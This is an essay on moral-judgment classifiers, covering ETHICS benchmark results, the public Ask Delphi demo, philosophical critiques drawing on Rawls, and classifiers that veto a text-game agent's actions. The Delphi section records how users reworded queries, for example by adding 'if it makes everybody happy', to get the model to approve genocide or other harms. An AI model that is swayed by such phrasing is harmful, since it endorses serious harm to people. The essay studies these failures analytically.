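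A model can predict labels accurately even when the labels are wrong. Kilov and colleagues compare moral prediction with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and those answers would be scored as correct. Delphi's test works the same way: if most annotators share a prejudice, a model that reproduces it scores higher than one that doesn't. Finding such errors requires a standard other than the annotators' own judgments.

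### General-purpose models since 2023

Delphi's lead over GPT-4 on the Norm Bank looks less impressive beside GPT-4's results on ETHICS. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023), a short early study, tested GPT-4 on samples of 50 or 100 items per task from the hard sets. GPT-4 scored 86% on commonsense morality, where Delphi had scored 69.0%. On justice, with 50 similar training examples in the prompt, it got 86% of groups and 96% of single items right. Because the samples were small, the commonsense score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, but GPT-4's lead over Delphi on that task is too large to be luck.

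In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Rodionov and colleagues asked whether a normal American would find the narrator's actions acceptable, GPT-4 was right on 95% of the short stories, compared with 78% when they asked whether the narrator did the right thing. For long stories, accuracy rose from 60% to 78% when they asked whether the author did the right or wrong thing instead of whether the author was an "asshole". They chose the better wording after seeing the results, so the reported scores slightly overstate GPT-4's accuracy. However, some of the answers counted as errors were defensible. For example, GPT-4 was marked wrong for answering that one bug was a poor reason to demand a new hotel room, but the researchers note that the right answer may depend on whether the bug was a housefly or a bed bug.

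More recent scores are higher still, at least in some tests. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports accuracy on ETHICS between 87.5% and 95.9%, depending on the model and the prompt. The best model scored 94.6% with no examples and without the training that had taken RoBERTa-large to 90.4%. Asking a model to reason before answering did not reliably help, and it widened the average gap between one model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 10 to almost 19 percentage points. Anyone who planned to veto actions above a fixed confidence level would need to check this gap for the exact prompt they used.

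Other tests give less favorable results. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 100 items from each of three datasets. The models scored 67% to 84% on ETHICS, 100% on Moral Stories and about 30% on Social Chemistry. The last two are sources of the Norm Bank, which Delphi was trained on, but their scores are hard to compare. The Social Chemistry items were labeled with moral categories, so the models presumably had to sort norms by kind rather than judge whether an action was bad. The low score is therefore little evidence of how well they make such judgments.

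Results since 2020 are hard to compare because researchers keep changing the test. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, used only the short commonsense scenarios and calculated accuracy over those for which a model gave a definite answer, so a model can improve its score by declining the difficult ones. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, and its answers may be in newer models' training data. With those reservations, general-purpose models now seem at least as good as the original ETHICS classifiers at predicting clear-cut everyday judgments. Accuracy on these judgments is no longer much of a reason to train a special classifier, though speed and cost may be.

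### When the relevant facts are buried

Test scenarios usually contain little except the facts that matter, because their writers have already left out irrelevant details such as the weather. An agent's surroundings are not filtered this way, and Kilov and colleagues designed two experiments to test how much the filtering had helped the models.

The first experiment gave six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) 12 scenarios from published research, including Moral Stories. Each model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public did the same. Then 590 other people, who were not philosophers, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five skills.

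The researchers used these choices to give each system a strength score, β, with the human answers fixed at zero. The chance that a system's answer is chosen over the human one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵝ). GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out relevant features, so its answer would be chosen about 58% of the time. Three other models also scored significantly higher than the human answers on this skill, and no model scored significantly lower on any of the five skills.

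The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with the relevant features scattered among irrelevant details and the morally loaded language removed. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. Claude's score fell the most, from 0.14 to −0.35, which corresponds to winning 41% of comparisons instead of 53%. The models were still competitive with people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, so their weakness was mainly in noticing and weighing the relevant facts.

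The reversal is a reason for caution about tidy test scenarios, but it is modest and its cause is uncertain. The new scenarios were unfamiliar as well as cluttered, so the models may have lost the benefit of having seen the old ones in training. The human answers were also the best of several for each scenario, while each model's was its first. Professional philosophers, who were added in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Perhaps ordinary people are as good at this as philosophers, or the raters were responding partly to style, a possibility Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

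Related work suggests that irrelevant material can also change the verdict itself. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) examined the effect of adding morally irrelevant emotional material to scenarios. Such material can shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity, according to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). The distractor study did not vary the position or number of distractors, or let them build up over a conversation, as they might for an agent that works for hours.

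Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic, although Lazar also worked on the two experiments with buried facts. They used a benchmark in which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. When three leading models wrote free answers, they covered 68% to 72% of the checklist. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, those covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed. So the models could name more of the relevant considerations than they had mentioned in their answers.

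But very small models did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. A long list of considerations will include most of what anyone else thought of, and writing one doesn't require deciding which consideration should settle the case. The dilemmas were also carefully prepared, so the result doesn't show how well the same models would do if they had to find the relevant facts themselves.

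## What happened when the public could question Delphi

From October 2021, anyone could try Delphi on situations outside its own datasets. People soon found verdicts far worse than they would expect from a score above 90%.

### From the launch to the last query

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) opened the Ask Delphi website on 14 October 2021 and released its research paper the same day. A visitor typed a situation or question, clicked "Ponder" and a few seconds later received a verdict and a link for sharing it on Twitter. Three days after the launch, Downes (2021) recommended the site in *Ask Delphi*, a post on a blog about online learning, although the site had failed from overload a few times. Downes found the answers generally good, but some were poor on trickier questions. Downes also quoted AI2's early description of Delphi as "a computational model for descriptive ethics", so the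 team was calling the model descriptive before the controversy grew.

Social media users began posting Delphi's flawed verdicts almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022). Within days, The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) and Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reported racist verdicts and described how easily a user could get a different answer by rewording the question. Some of the worst verdicts came from Delphi's comparison mode, which, for example, rated being straight as more acceptable than being gay. AI2 appeared to have switched that mode off by the time The Verge published.

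Both articles explained that the judgments did not come from Reddit users, but entry 146 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, omits that distinction and describes a model "trained via Reddit threads". The entry, *Research Prototype AI, Delphi, Reportedly Gave Racially Biased Answers on Ethics*, lists 22 October 2021 as the incident date and minority groups as the party allegedly harmed. Its three reports are the articles from The Verge, Futurism and the New York Times, and it adds no separate investigation.

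AI2 changed the website in steps. An early disclaimer described the demo as a way to study "the promises and limitations of machine ethics". By the time Futurism covered it, AI2 had added a warning that Delphi was in a test phase and that nobody should use it for advice, along with a note that the model's answers were guesses at what an average American might think. Later, visitors had to accept terms and conditions with three checkboxes before they could ask anything, according to Carnegie Council.

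*Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021), a New York Times article published in November, describes a smaller change. At launch, Delphi had answered a question about whether to have an abortion with "Delphi says: you should". By the time of the article, AI2 had replaced "says" with "speculates". By January 2022, each answer also carried a note that Delphi extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022).

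The team also changed the software. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that the researchers added several filters to correct the output, and that AI2 was adjusting how it reviews programs before public release. Some of the silliest verdicts disappeared between versions 1.0 and 1.0.4, including one that it was immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. But the terms for 1.0.4 still warned that users could prompt Delphi to make offensive statements. By July 2022 the public site was running Delphi+, which the team had retrained partly on queries that Delphi had answered badly.

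Most of the traffic came early. Metz reported more than three million visits in the first weeks, and GeekWire reported three million unique queries, which may be the same figure described differently. In a July 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues put the total at over four million queries. AI2's December 2021 newsletter also reported millions of inputs, but it misdated the release to November.

The website seems to have closed without an announcement. The best evidence for a date comes from an unofficial software package that let other programs query Delphi through the website. The package's listing, Socket's *delphi-ai*, describes it as "permanently broken" and gives 30 September 2024 as its last update. The site, or at least the part that answered queries from other programs, had therefore probably stopped working by then. AI2's undated *Featured Demos* list still has a link for trying Delphi,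 but the list may be older than the closure. The code page that Jiang and colleagues last updated in February 2025 offers no public demo.

The package was meant to let programmers build Delphi into their own projects. Anyone who had used it to give an agent a conscience would have found that Delphi no longer returned answers.

### Verdicts that changed with a person's identity

Futurism reported two queries to Delphi that differed in one word. Delphi answered "It's okay" to "a white man walking towards you at night". When the man was Black, it gave an answer that Futurism described as clearly racist. If nothing else changed between the queries, the difference in the answers was due to the man's race. A matched pair like this is better evidence than a single shocking verdict, because a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct answer.

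The query is also an odd one for a moral classifier because it describes a stranger walking, not something the user did or could decide to do. A person would probably ask what the question was, but Delphi couldn't, so it applied a phrase meant for conduct to a kind of person. The Verge found that it did the same with countries, calling America "good" and Somalia "dangerous". Delphi also approved of a white supremacist slogan, even though the Norm Bank included examples of offensive speech.

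Some of these differences survived the updates. In January 2022, Delphi accepted telling a Christian that God does not exist but called it wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing. Nautilus presented this pair as an example of social bias, and it may well be one, but it is less clear-cut than the example of the men walking at night. Someone could hold that Muslims, as a minority in the United States, deserve more tact about religion, and the annotators may have thought so. A matched pair shows that identity affected the verdict, but for some pairs people will disagree about whether it should have.

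Jiang and colleagues treated the walking example as evidence of a gap in the Norm Bank and used similar queries when they retrained the model.

### Harm excused by a benefit

Delphi called genocide wrong when asked about it plainly, but GeekWire reports that users got it to accept genocide by adding "if it makes everybody happy". The Verge found that nearly the same phrase made Delphi accept immoral acts of any kind. In AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*, even the selfish condition "if I really want to" was enough for Delphi to excuse all sorts of crimes, including murder.

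Jiang and colleagues use a similar query, "performing genocide if it creates jobs", to illustrate mistakes that Delphi makes and humans rarely do. A person can see at once that new jobs don't outweigh the deaths. Delphi seems to have learned that a stated benefit usually improves a verdict, which is true of most everyday situations and explains why it could accept killing a bear to save a child. This sensitivity to context had looked like Delphi's main strength, but it also made Delphi easy to fool, because Delphi had apparently not learned to compare the size of the benefit with the size of the harm. The researchers acknowledge that trade-offs between harms and benefits were under-represented in the Norm Bank, so Delphi had few examples to learn from.

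Adding a phrase could also make Delphi judge a harmless act negatively. It called "standing still without apologizing" and "making pancakes without apologizing" rude. Presumably most training examples that mentioned a missing apology described acts that called for one.

Other reversals came from describing the same conduct in friendlier words. Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". It called "having an abortion" okay and "aborting a baby" murder. The Verge guessed that the harsher wording is associated with opposition to abortion. That makes the second pair partly defensible, because a model that predicts what people say should be affected by loaded language if people are. The first pair is much harder to defend this way, because ordinary Americans seem unlikely to accept having a few beers while driving.

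How much this matters for an artificial conscience depends on who writes the descriptions. Commands in a text adventure, such as "I take ring", are too short to include an excuse. An agent that describes its own plans and gives reasons for them could easily produce sentences like the ones Delphi misclassified, even if no one intended a trick.

### Reversals when a number changed

Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked Delphi about killing one person to save different numbers of others. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, who wrote the article for Carnegie Council, asked it about spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. The table lists the two sets of questions in order of the number of people saved and the amount spent.

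| Situation | Amount | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one person to save others | 1 person | should not |
| | 100 people | should |
| | 101 people | should not |
| Spending on Christmas presents | $15 | reasonable |
| | $15,000 | okay |
| | $15 million | okay |
| | $15 billion | wasteful |

Austerweil's result is the most damaging of the public examples because people can recognise the mistake without any moral theory. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong will say no all three times. Someone who counts lives may say yes once the number is large enough, but will not go back to no when one more life is at stake. Delphi's three answers fit neither view, nor any other defensible view. The model probably responded to the numbers as pieces of text, and "100" is far more common than "101". AI2 was updating the software in those weeks, and Metz doesn't say whether all three queries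 went to the same version, so an update could conceivably have caused one of the reversals.

Delphi's answers about spending on Christmas presents are a different kind of failure. In order of size, they are consistent, since approval weakens as the sum grows and then turns into disapproval. They look erratic in Allen and Karlan's list because the $15 billion verdict comes before the one for $15 million. But Delphi starts to disapprove only somewhere above $15 million, which is absurd. Allen and Karlan joke that less privileged families may find Delphi's opinions skewed in favor of the rich. A more likely explanation is that the training data contained sums that ordinary people spend, and nothing from which the model could learn how far $15 million is from any of them.

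The designer of an artificial conscience could detect the first failure automatically by varying the number in a query and checking that the verdict reverses at most once. Consistency checks like this would miss the second, because a model can be consistent and still have the threshold in the wrong place.

### How often Delphi failed

These examples don't show how often Delphi failed, because visitors tried to make it fail and posted the results when they succeeded. They had little reason to post unsurprising answers, such as disapproval of theft. Journalists then chose the most striking of the posted cases, and the same few examples appear in article after article.

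Screenshots of Delphi's failures are also weak evidence against the published score. The first version of the paper reported that crowdworkers accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers. At that rate, three million queries would still have produced about 237,000 bad answers. The viral failures are therefore compatible with the reported figure, but also with a much lower one.

GeekWire reported that Delphi's accuracy fell from 92.1% in the lab to "a little over 80%" once it was online, which is the closest thing available to a rate from public use. Applied to three million queries, that would mean somewhat fewer than 600,000 bad answers. But the article doesn't explain who judged the answers or how the queries were sampled. Any such figure also depends on who used the site. If the people trying to trick Delphi had left, its accuracy would probably have risen without any change in the software.

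More favorable reports are also weak evidence, because each rests on a few questions chosen by one person. The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked whether it was right to leave one's body to science, and Delphi said it was. Churchland was somewhat impressed but noted that a human ethicist would have asked for more information first. Delphi also told Churchland that it was not right to convict a man of rape on the evidence of a prostitute, an answer Metz calls contentious, to say the least. The writer for GeekWire tried a handful of political questions and thought Delphi did remarkably well. Delphi called higher proportional taxes for the poor "regressive", which is the correct technical term but leaves open whether they are acceptable.

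Delphi had serious failures that were easy to find. People found them within a few days, without access to the model's parameters or training data. One software developer asked whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and Delphi said she should.

The updates are hard to assess from outside for a related reason. Once the team had corrected a well-known example, anybody who repeated it got a better answer, but this is little evidence of how Delphi answered similar queries that nobody had posted. The potatoes example disappeared from the list of failures between versions 1.0 and 1.0.4, while the example about the Christian and the Muslim was still there in January. Counting the remaining errors would take a fixed set of queries that nobody had chosen for their notoriety.

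### Research demonstration or moral authority

The team's main reply was that people had misunderstood what the website was for. "Delphi is not built to give people advice," Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, told Futurism. Jiang described it as a research prototype and said the current version was meant to show how far machines still were from human moral reasoning. On this view, each bad verdict the public found was an experimental result, and the team did use the failed queries as training data.

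Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that the charge that Delphi set itself up as an authority was "an irrational response", because people also treat each other in ethically informed ways without becoming authorities over one another. Choi compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong, which people don't think makes the child a moral authority.

The critics' answer concerned the form of the website. It bore the name of an oracle, returned a confident verdict on anything, and made the verdict easy to pass on without the page around it. The Verge compared its appeal to the "addictive certainty" of a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Karlan told Futurism that whatever disclaimers AI2 added, people who knew little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and think the statement had moral authority. (Karlan was a friend of the Futurism reporter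 and co-wrote the Carnegie Council article, so these two sources count as one critic more than as two.)

The critics were right, at least about the wording. "You should" is a normative claim, even when the word before it is "speculates" instead of "says". A descriptive model could have reported that most of its annotators would probably approve, which is clumsy but true. The later notes about average Americans and US crowd workers came closer to this kind of description, but the verdicts kept their old form. Even GeekWire, in a friendly article, concluded that the presentation had led many people to assume that AI2 was building a replacement for human judgment.

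It is much less certain whether anyone acted on Delphi's verdicts. The articles describe people testing Delphi, laughing at it and being offended by it, but none describes a person who followed its advice. The worry that people will act on a verdict may apply more to later systems. Brown Political Review's *Artificial Ethics* points out that Delphi's mistakes were obvious, and that people may trust a more sophisticated version because they can no longer spot its errors. If so, updates that remove the ridiculous answers first could make the remaining errors more dangerous.

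In a blog post, the team conceded that it had made mistakes and had not expected people on the internet to be so adversarial. Allen and Karlan argued in Carnegie Council that anyone who half remembered Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company had to withdraw within 24 hours because of racist and sexist tweets, should have foreseen what happened with Delphi. They allowed that Delphi was not quite as bad, since it did not learn from its users in real time.

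The defence that Delphi was only a research demonstration is also hard to reconcile with the project's larger aim. Metz reports that its creators hoped to build an ethical framework that engineers could install in any online service, robot or vehicle. The disclaimers told people not to take advice from Delphi, and a person who reads one can give the verdict less weight, but a program that receives only the verdict will act on it without that caution.

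## Whether predicted judgments can guide conduct

Even if a classifier could predict without error what its annotators would say about any action, the designer of an agent would still need a reason to make the agent comply. Jiang and colleagues draw part of such a reason from the philosopher John Rawls, but they do not say that anyone should obey Delphi. Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the whole project rests on a mistake. They extended the argument to similar models, including those trained on ETHICS, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

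### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide between competing interests, and proposed looking for one in the judgments sensible people already make. His procedure is to choose the judges, choose which of their judgments to trust, and then find principles that would reproduce those judgments.

Competent judges need only normal intelligence, but they must know how the world works and the facts of the case. They must also be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, staying open to new evidence and trying to allow for personal bias. They need enough sympathy and imagination to weigh other people's interests as carefully as their own. Rawls deliberately left moral views out of the definition. The principles are supposed to gain support from the fact that competent judges already decide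 as the principles require, which would prove nothing if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

Even a competent judge can decide badly when frightened, ill-informed or personally involved, so Rawls used only "considered" judgments, which have to meet seven conditions. One condition is stability, so if a third of competent judges decide a type of case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, none of their judgments on such cases count.

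The last step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. The principles must be general and worded so that people without training in logic can use them. They are unsatisfactory if they conflict with even one considered judgment, or give no answer in a case where there is one. Rawls presumed that principles that passed this test would at least come close to the reasonable ones, if any exist.

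In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also let principles correct judgments. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) describes a simple version of the method, in which a person starts with initial judgments, filters them, proposes principles that fit them, and revises either the judgments or the principles where they conflict. For example, someone may believe that employers should hire the ablest applicant but also see nothing wrong when a local firm turns away Roma applicants. On reflection, that person may keep the principle and give up the judgment. Rawls called the resulting agreement between principles and judgments reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking this agreement is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

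### How far Delphi follows the procedure

Delphi resembles the 1951 procedure in that it starts from many people's judgments on mostly familiar cases and extends the pattern to new ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that Rawls never carried the procedure out, and could not realistically have done so with the technology of the time. But they report no screening of workers for the four traits of a competent judge, and their data meet only some of the conditions for a considered judgment:

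| Rawls's condition | The judgments behind Delphi |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Probably yes |
| The judge gains nothing personally from the verdict | Probably yes, since workers judged strangers |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Partly: many situations from Reddit and Dear Abby are real, but workers invented those in ETHICS and Moral Stories |
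| The judge has studied the facts, and everyone concerned has had a say | No: workers read a short text, often by one of the parties |
| The judge feels certain | Likely in ETHICS, which has only clear cases, and unknown elsewhere |
| Competent judges agree at other times and places | Partly: ETHICS required four of five workers to agree, but the Delphi team added no such filter to the other sources |
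| The judge did not consciously apply a principle | Not in Moral Stories, where workers started from a rule |

The condition about facts matters a lot for an agent that has to act. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. A worker's judgment of a sentence describing a situation may therefore differ from the judgment the same worker would make in that situation.

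Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in studies of this kind, but answer that ordinary people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. That stability doesn't establish competence, since a prejudice can also be stable across groups.

A bigger departure from Rawls is that Delphi has no stated principles. It relies instead on parameters that nobody can read as general rules or apply by hand. People can dispute stated principles, and in Rawls's later method they could use them to reject a prejudice that most of the judges share. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium. They also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi with ten written rules, but they took these from the philosopher Bernard Gert, not from patterns in the Norm Bank. Rawls's work therefore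 supports collecting judgments as a first step, but not giving authority to a model built from those judgments alone.

### When a prediction becomes a penalty

Talat and colleagues deny that Delphi is a descriptive model. They argue that a moral judgment ranks some actions above others, so a model that generates moral judgments is prescriptive, whatever its developers intend. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues called the Norm Bank a textbook, which a purely descriptive model wouldn't require. Talat and colleagues note that in the original Delphi paper, three of the developers marked some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct, including the answer that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises only moderation. Whether or not the answer is correct, researchers who wanted to describe public opinion would have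 asked the public whether it was typical.

Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981, and its researchers report each country's dominant answers without endorsing them. On this view, Delphi's output is the same kind of information. The claim that people should follow the dominant opinion needs further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not provide.

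The reply is logically sound. A person can report that most annotators would call an action wrong without agreeing with them. This holds even for new cases, because a forecast of what people would say is still a claim about people. However, a survey also reports who answered and how many disagreed, and a reader can't learn either from "it's wrong". Jiang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people are more likely to condemn an action if they believe most others try to avoid it. So even an honest description can reinforce a norm, which was part of the original worry.

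The defence that a classifier only describes moral judgments no longer works once its verdicts penalise or block an action. In the jeweller's shop, a classifier may predict correctly that most annotators would call "I take ring" wrong. It doesn't follow that a program should subtract 10 from the action's Q-value. A game designer who wanted a convincing thief could use the same prediction to add 10. Whoever subtracts 10 is deciding that the agent ought to avoid what the annotators would condemn, and how much reward it ought to give up to do so. Although the classifier may be purely descriptive, the people who connect it to the agent are making these normative decisions.

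Jiang and colleagues have themselves used Delphi to guide another system's output. In one experiment, a language model proposed five candidates for each new sentence of a story. Delphi scored the candidates, and the program normally kept the one with the largest gap between its "positive" and "negative" scores. Human raters gave the finished stories prosocial scores 12.1% to 30.5% above those of the best alternative methods. Jiang and colleagues also list steering game agents among Delphi's positive uses. Their refusal to endorse prescriptive use concerns human decisions, and they leave it to people to decide when automated systems should apply a model like Delphi.

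Letting predicted moral judgments guide an agent's conduct needs a justification, and there is a modest one. Most of the people an agent affects had no part in choosing its goals. The agent imposes less on them if it follows norms that most people accept than if it does whatever maximizes its reward. This argument doesn't depend on the majority being an authority on morals, and it is strong enough to justify a veto on stealing from a shop. It is much weaker where the people affected disagree, and it fails where the majority approves of mistreating some of them.

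### What a majority can and cannot settle

Talat and colleagues argue that an average of opinions is no substitute for a system of ethics, because it mostly reflects the status quo. They think crowdsourced ethics misapplies an idea that Francis Galton illustrated in 1907, when he described a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess fell very near the true weight. The guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgment. Majorities have also held views that Talat and colleagues consider plainly wrong, such as the prejudice against Roma that is still dominant in parts of Europe.

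Jiang and colleagues defend the use of people's moral judgments without taking a position on whether morality is objective or a human construction. If there are objective moral truths, they argue, combining many judgments may bring people closer to them, just as averaging many guesses gives a better estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. If morality is a human construction, the judgments are a first approximation of what people construct it from.

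The marbles comparison works only if people's errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 101 people judge a case independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority then has about a 98% chance of being right. If each person has only a 40% chance, perhaps because many of them share a prejudice, the majority's chance falls to about 2%, and asking more people lowers it further. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers have shared prejudices, and this defence fails in the cases those prejudices affect.

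Majorities can also go wrong when nobody is prejudiced or careless. For example, three judges might consider whether a man was wrong to break his promise to help a friend move house. They all accept that he was wrong if, and only if, the promise was binding and he had no good excuse.

| | The promise was binding | He had no good excuse | Breaking it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
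| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each of the three judges is consistent, their majority answers contradict each other. In separate two-to-one votes, they find that the promise was binding, that there was no excuse for breaking it, and that breaking it was fine. A classifier that predicted the majority's answer to every question would contradict itself and still score 100% on a held-out test. The result would be the same if each judge were replaced by a thousand people who think the same way.

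In such a case, the agent's action depends on how its designer phrases the query. If the program submits the question of whether breaking the promise is wrong, the answer is no, and the agent may go ahead. If the program submits the two narrower questions and applies the rule that all three judges accept, it blocks the action. The votes don't determine which approach is better. A consistency check could detect the clash, but it would have to overrule one of the three majorities to resolve it.

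This example supports the claim that an average of opinions is not an ethical system, without assuming that morality differs from the weight of an ox. But it applies only to contested questions. If more than two thirds of the judges had backed each of the three majority answers, fewer than a third would have rejected any one of them, so at least one judge would have accepted all three, which no consistent judge can do. The 80% agreement behind the short ETHICS scenarios is above two thirds, although different workers may have judged different scenarios. The situations an agent meets are not filtered for agreement in this way.

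### One answer from people who disagree

Jiang and colleagues originally presented the diversity of the Norm Bank's judgments as a strength. Talat and colleagues think this conflicts with the model's aim. Researchers who describe a population expect its members to disagree, but a model meant to prescribe what is right has to produce a single answer. They argue that a moral framework based on contradictory judgments would contradict itself. In the earlier paper, they also doubted that the views were diverse, because merging several datasets adds variety to the text but doesn't show that the workers held different moral views.

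Jiang and colleagues call the argument about contradiction philosophically mistaken. The final principles of an ethical theory have to be consistent, but the judgments it starts from do not. They compare these judgments to scientific data, which often conflict until better sampling or a better theory resolves the conflict. They are right. As *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* explains, people can discard every judgment that rests on bad information, faulty deduction or self-interest and still be left with many contradictions, which reflective equilibrium is meant to resolve.

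Delphi, however, handles disagreement much more crudely. Suppose 60% of workers would call an action wrong and 40% would call it okay. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of p, its average loss on this action is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A well-trained model therefore captures the split. But when it returns only the likelier answer, it leaves out the view of the 40%, and nobody has considered their reasons. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies as philosophical theories require, so their reply defends some future system better than it defends Delphi.

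One open question is whether a moral classifier could output a range of opinions instead of a single verdict. If so, an artificial conscience could veto only the actions that nearly everyone would condemn.

### Manners, allergies and morals

Some of Delphi's verdicts have little to do with morality. It labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", and it returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both "if you're Mormon" and "if you're pregnant". Talat and colleagues object that the Norm Bank mixes health advice, religious rules and political attitudes with moral judgment. The mixing is easy to miss because "should" has several meanings. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

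Jiang and colleagues reply that recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions, so they included a wide range of "socio-moral" judgments. This is a fair defence of including etiquette. Delphi classifies mowing the lawn late at night as rude, and most people would see something moral in not waking the neighbours. But the defence doesn't justify including the soy milk example, because someone with an allergy who drinks it has made a mistake and wronged nobody.

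The mixture causes a practical problem for an artificial conscience. Delphi returned "it's bad" for the soy milk and also for driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car, so a veto based on this verdict would block both equally. An agent may well benefit from being steered away from things that would damage it, but its designer would probably want to weigh such damage differently from theft. Some of Delphi's other phrases do make this distinction, such as "it's dangerous" for mixing bleach with ammonia.

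### Who answers for a blocked action

Talat and colleagues argue that people hold agents accountable for what they do, and that a model is not an agent in this sense. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgments, but they don't control or know about the new verdicts a model derives from them. Those verdicts seem to express popular opinion, but they are not the view of any particular person or company. Talat and colleagues add that some laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, give people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect their rights or legitimate interests. People affected by a moral prediction hidden inside an autonomous system will have little chance to contest it.

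Jiang and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but in 2022 they wrote that humans, not algorithms, should decide whether and how automated systems apply a model like Delphi. They also supported regulation, and listed making a model's decisions "traceable and accountable" as an open problem. They rightly place responsibility on the people who use the model, but they say little about how anyone could hold those people accountable.

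The fact that nobody can hold a model responsible is not by itself a reason to avoid using one. Talat and colleagues themselves recommend simple safety devices such as the seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. The manufacturer is responsible for the seat belt, and the people who choose a classifier, its cut-off and its penalty can likewise answer for what it blocks. Their position is more difficult, because people broadly agree on what a seat belt should do in a crash but often disagree about what a conscience should forbid.

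More broadly, Talat and colleagues also worry that a model that turns existing judgments into norms leaves no room for debate, a result they call "populism without democracy". Societies came to reject slavery, for example, because people argued against the accepted view. Jiang and colleagues agree that morality changes, and propose to keep updating such models in consultation with the public. Updates would stop a model from enforcing the norms of 2021 forever, but would not help a person who wants to dispute a particular verdict today.

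A verdict is easier to dispute when it is used as a veto than when it is used to shape rewards during training. With a veto, the program can record the description it sent to the classifier, the verdict it received, and the Q-values before and after the penalty. Someone who objects can then check whether the description was misleading, the verdict was mistaken or the penalty was too large. Reward shaping leaves no such record of an individual decision, and no single verdict explains why the trained agent refuses to do something. This is a reason to prefer a veto for decisions that affect people's interests, even where reward shaping would produce the same behavior.

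## Experiments with an ETHICS classifier that vetoes a game agent's actions

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues connected an ETHICS classifier to an agent that plays text adventures and measured how much harm the agent did with and without it. The veto cut harm to others by 39% and barely changed the agent's score. But the agent earned less than 4% of the available points either way, so the result is hard to extend to agents that play well.

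### How the games record harm

Jiminy Cricket consists of 25 Infocom games with 3,712 labels inserted into the source code. When a command triggers a labelled event, the program prints the label for the researchers' software to record. The ordinary agent never receives the label and learns only from the game's points.

Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or someone else, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Among harms to others, killing a person is rated 3, theft 2, and trespassing or lying 1. A failed attempt is rated one point lower than the completed act, with a minimum of 1. In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, an agent typed "get glasses" in front of a blind guard. The game blocked this as "blind theft", so the failed attempt was rated 1.

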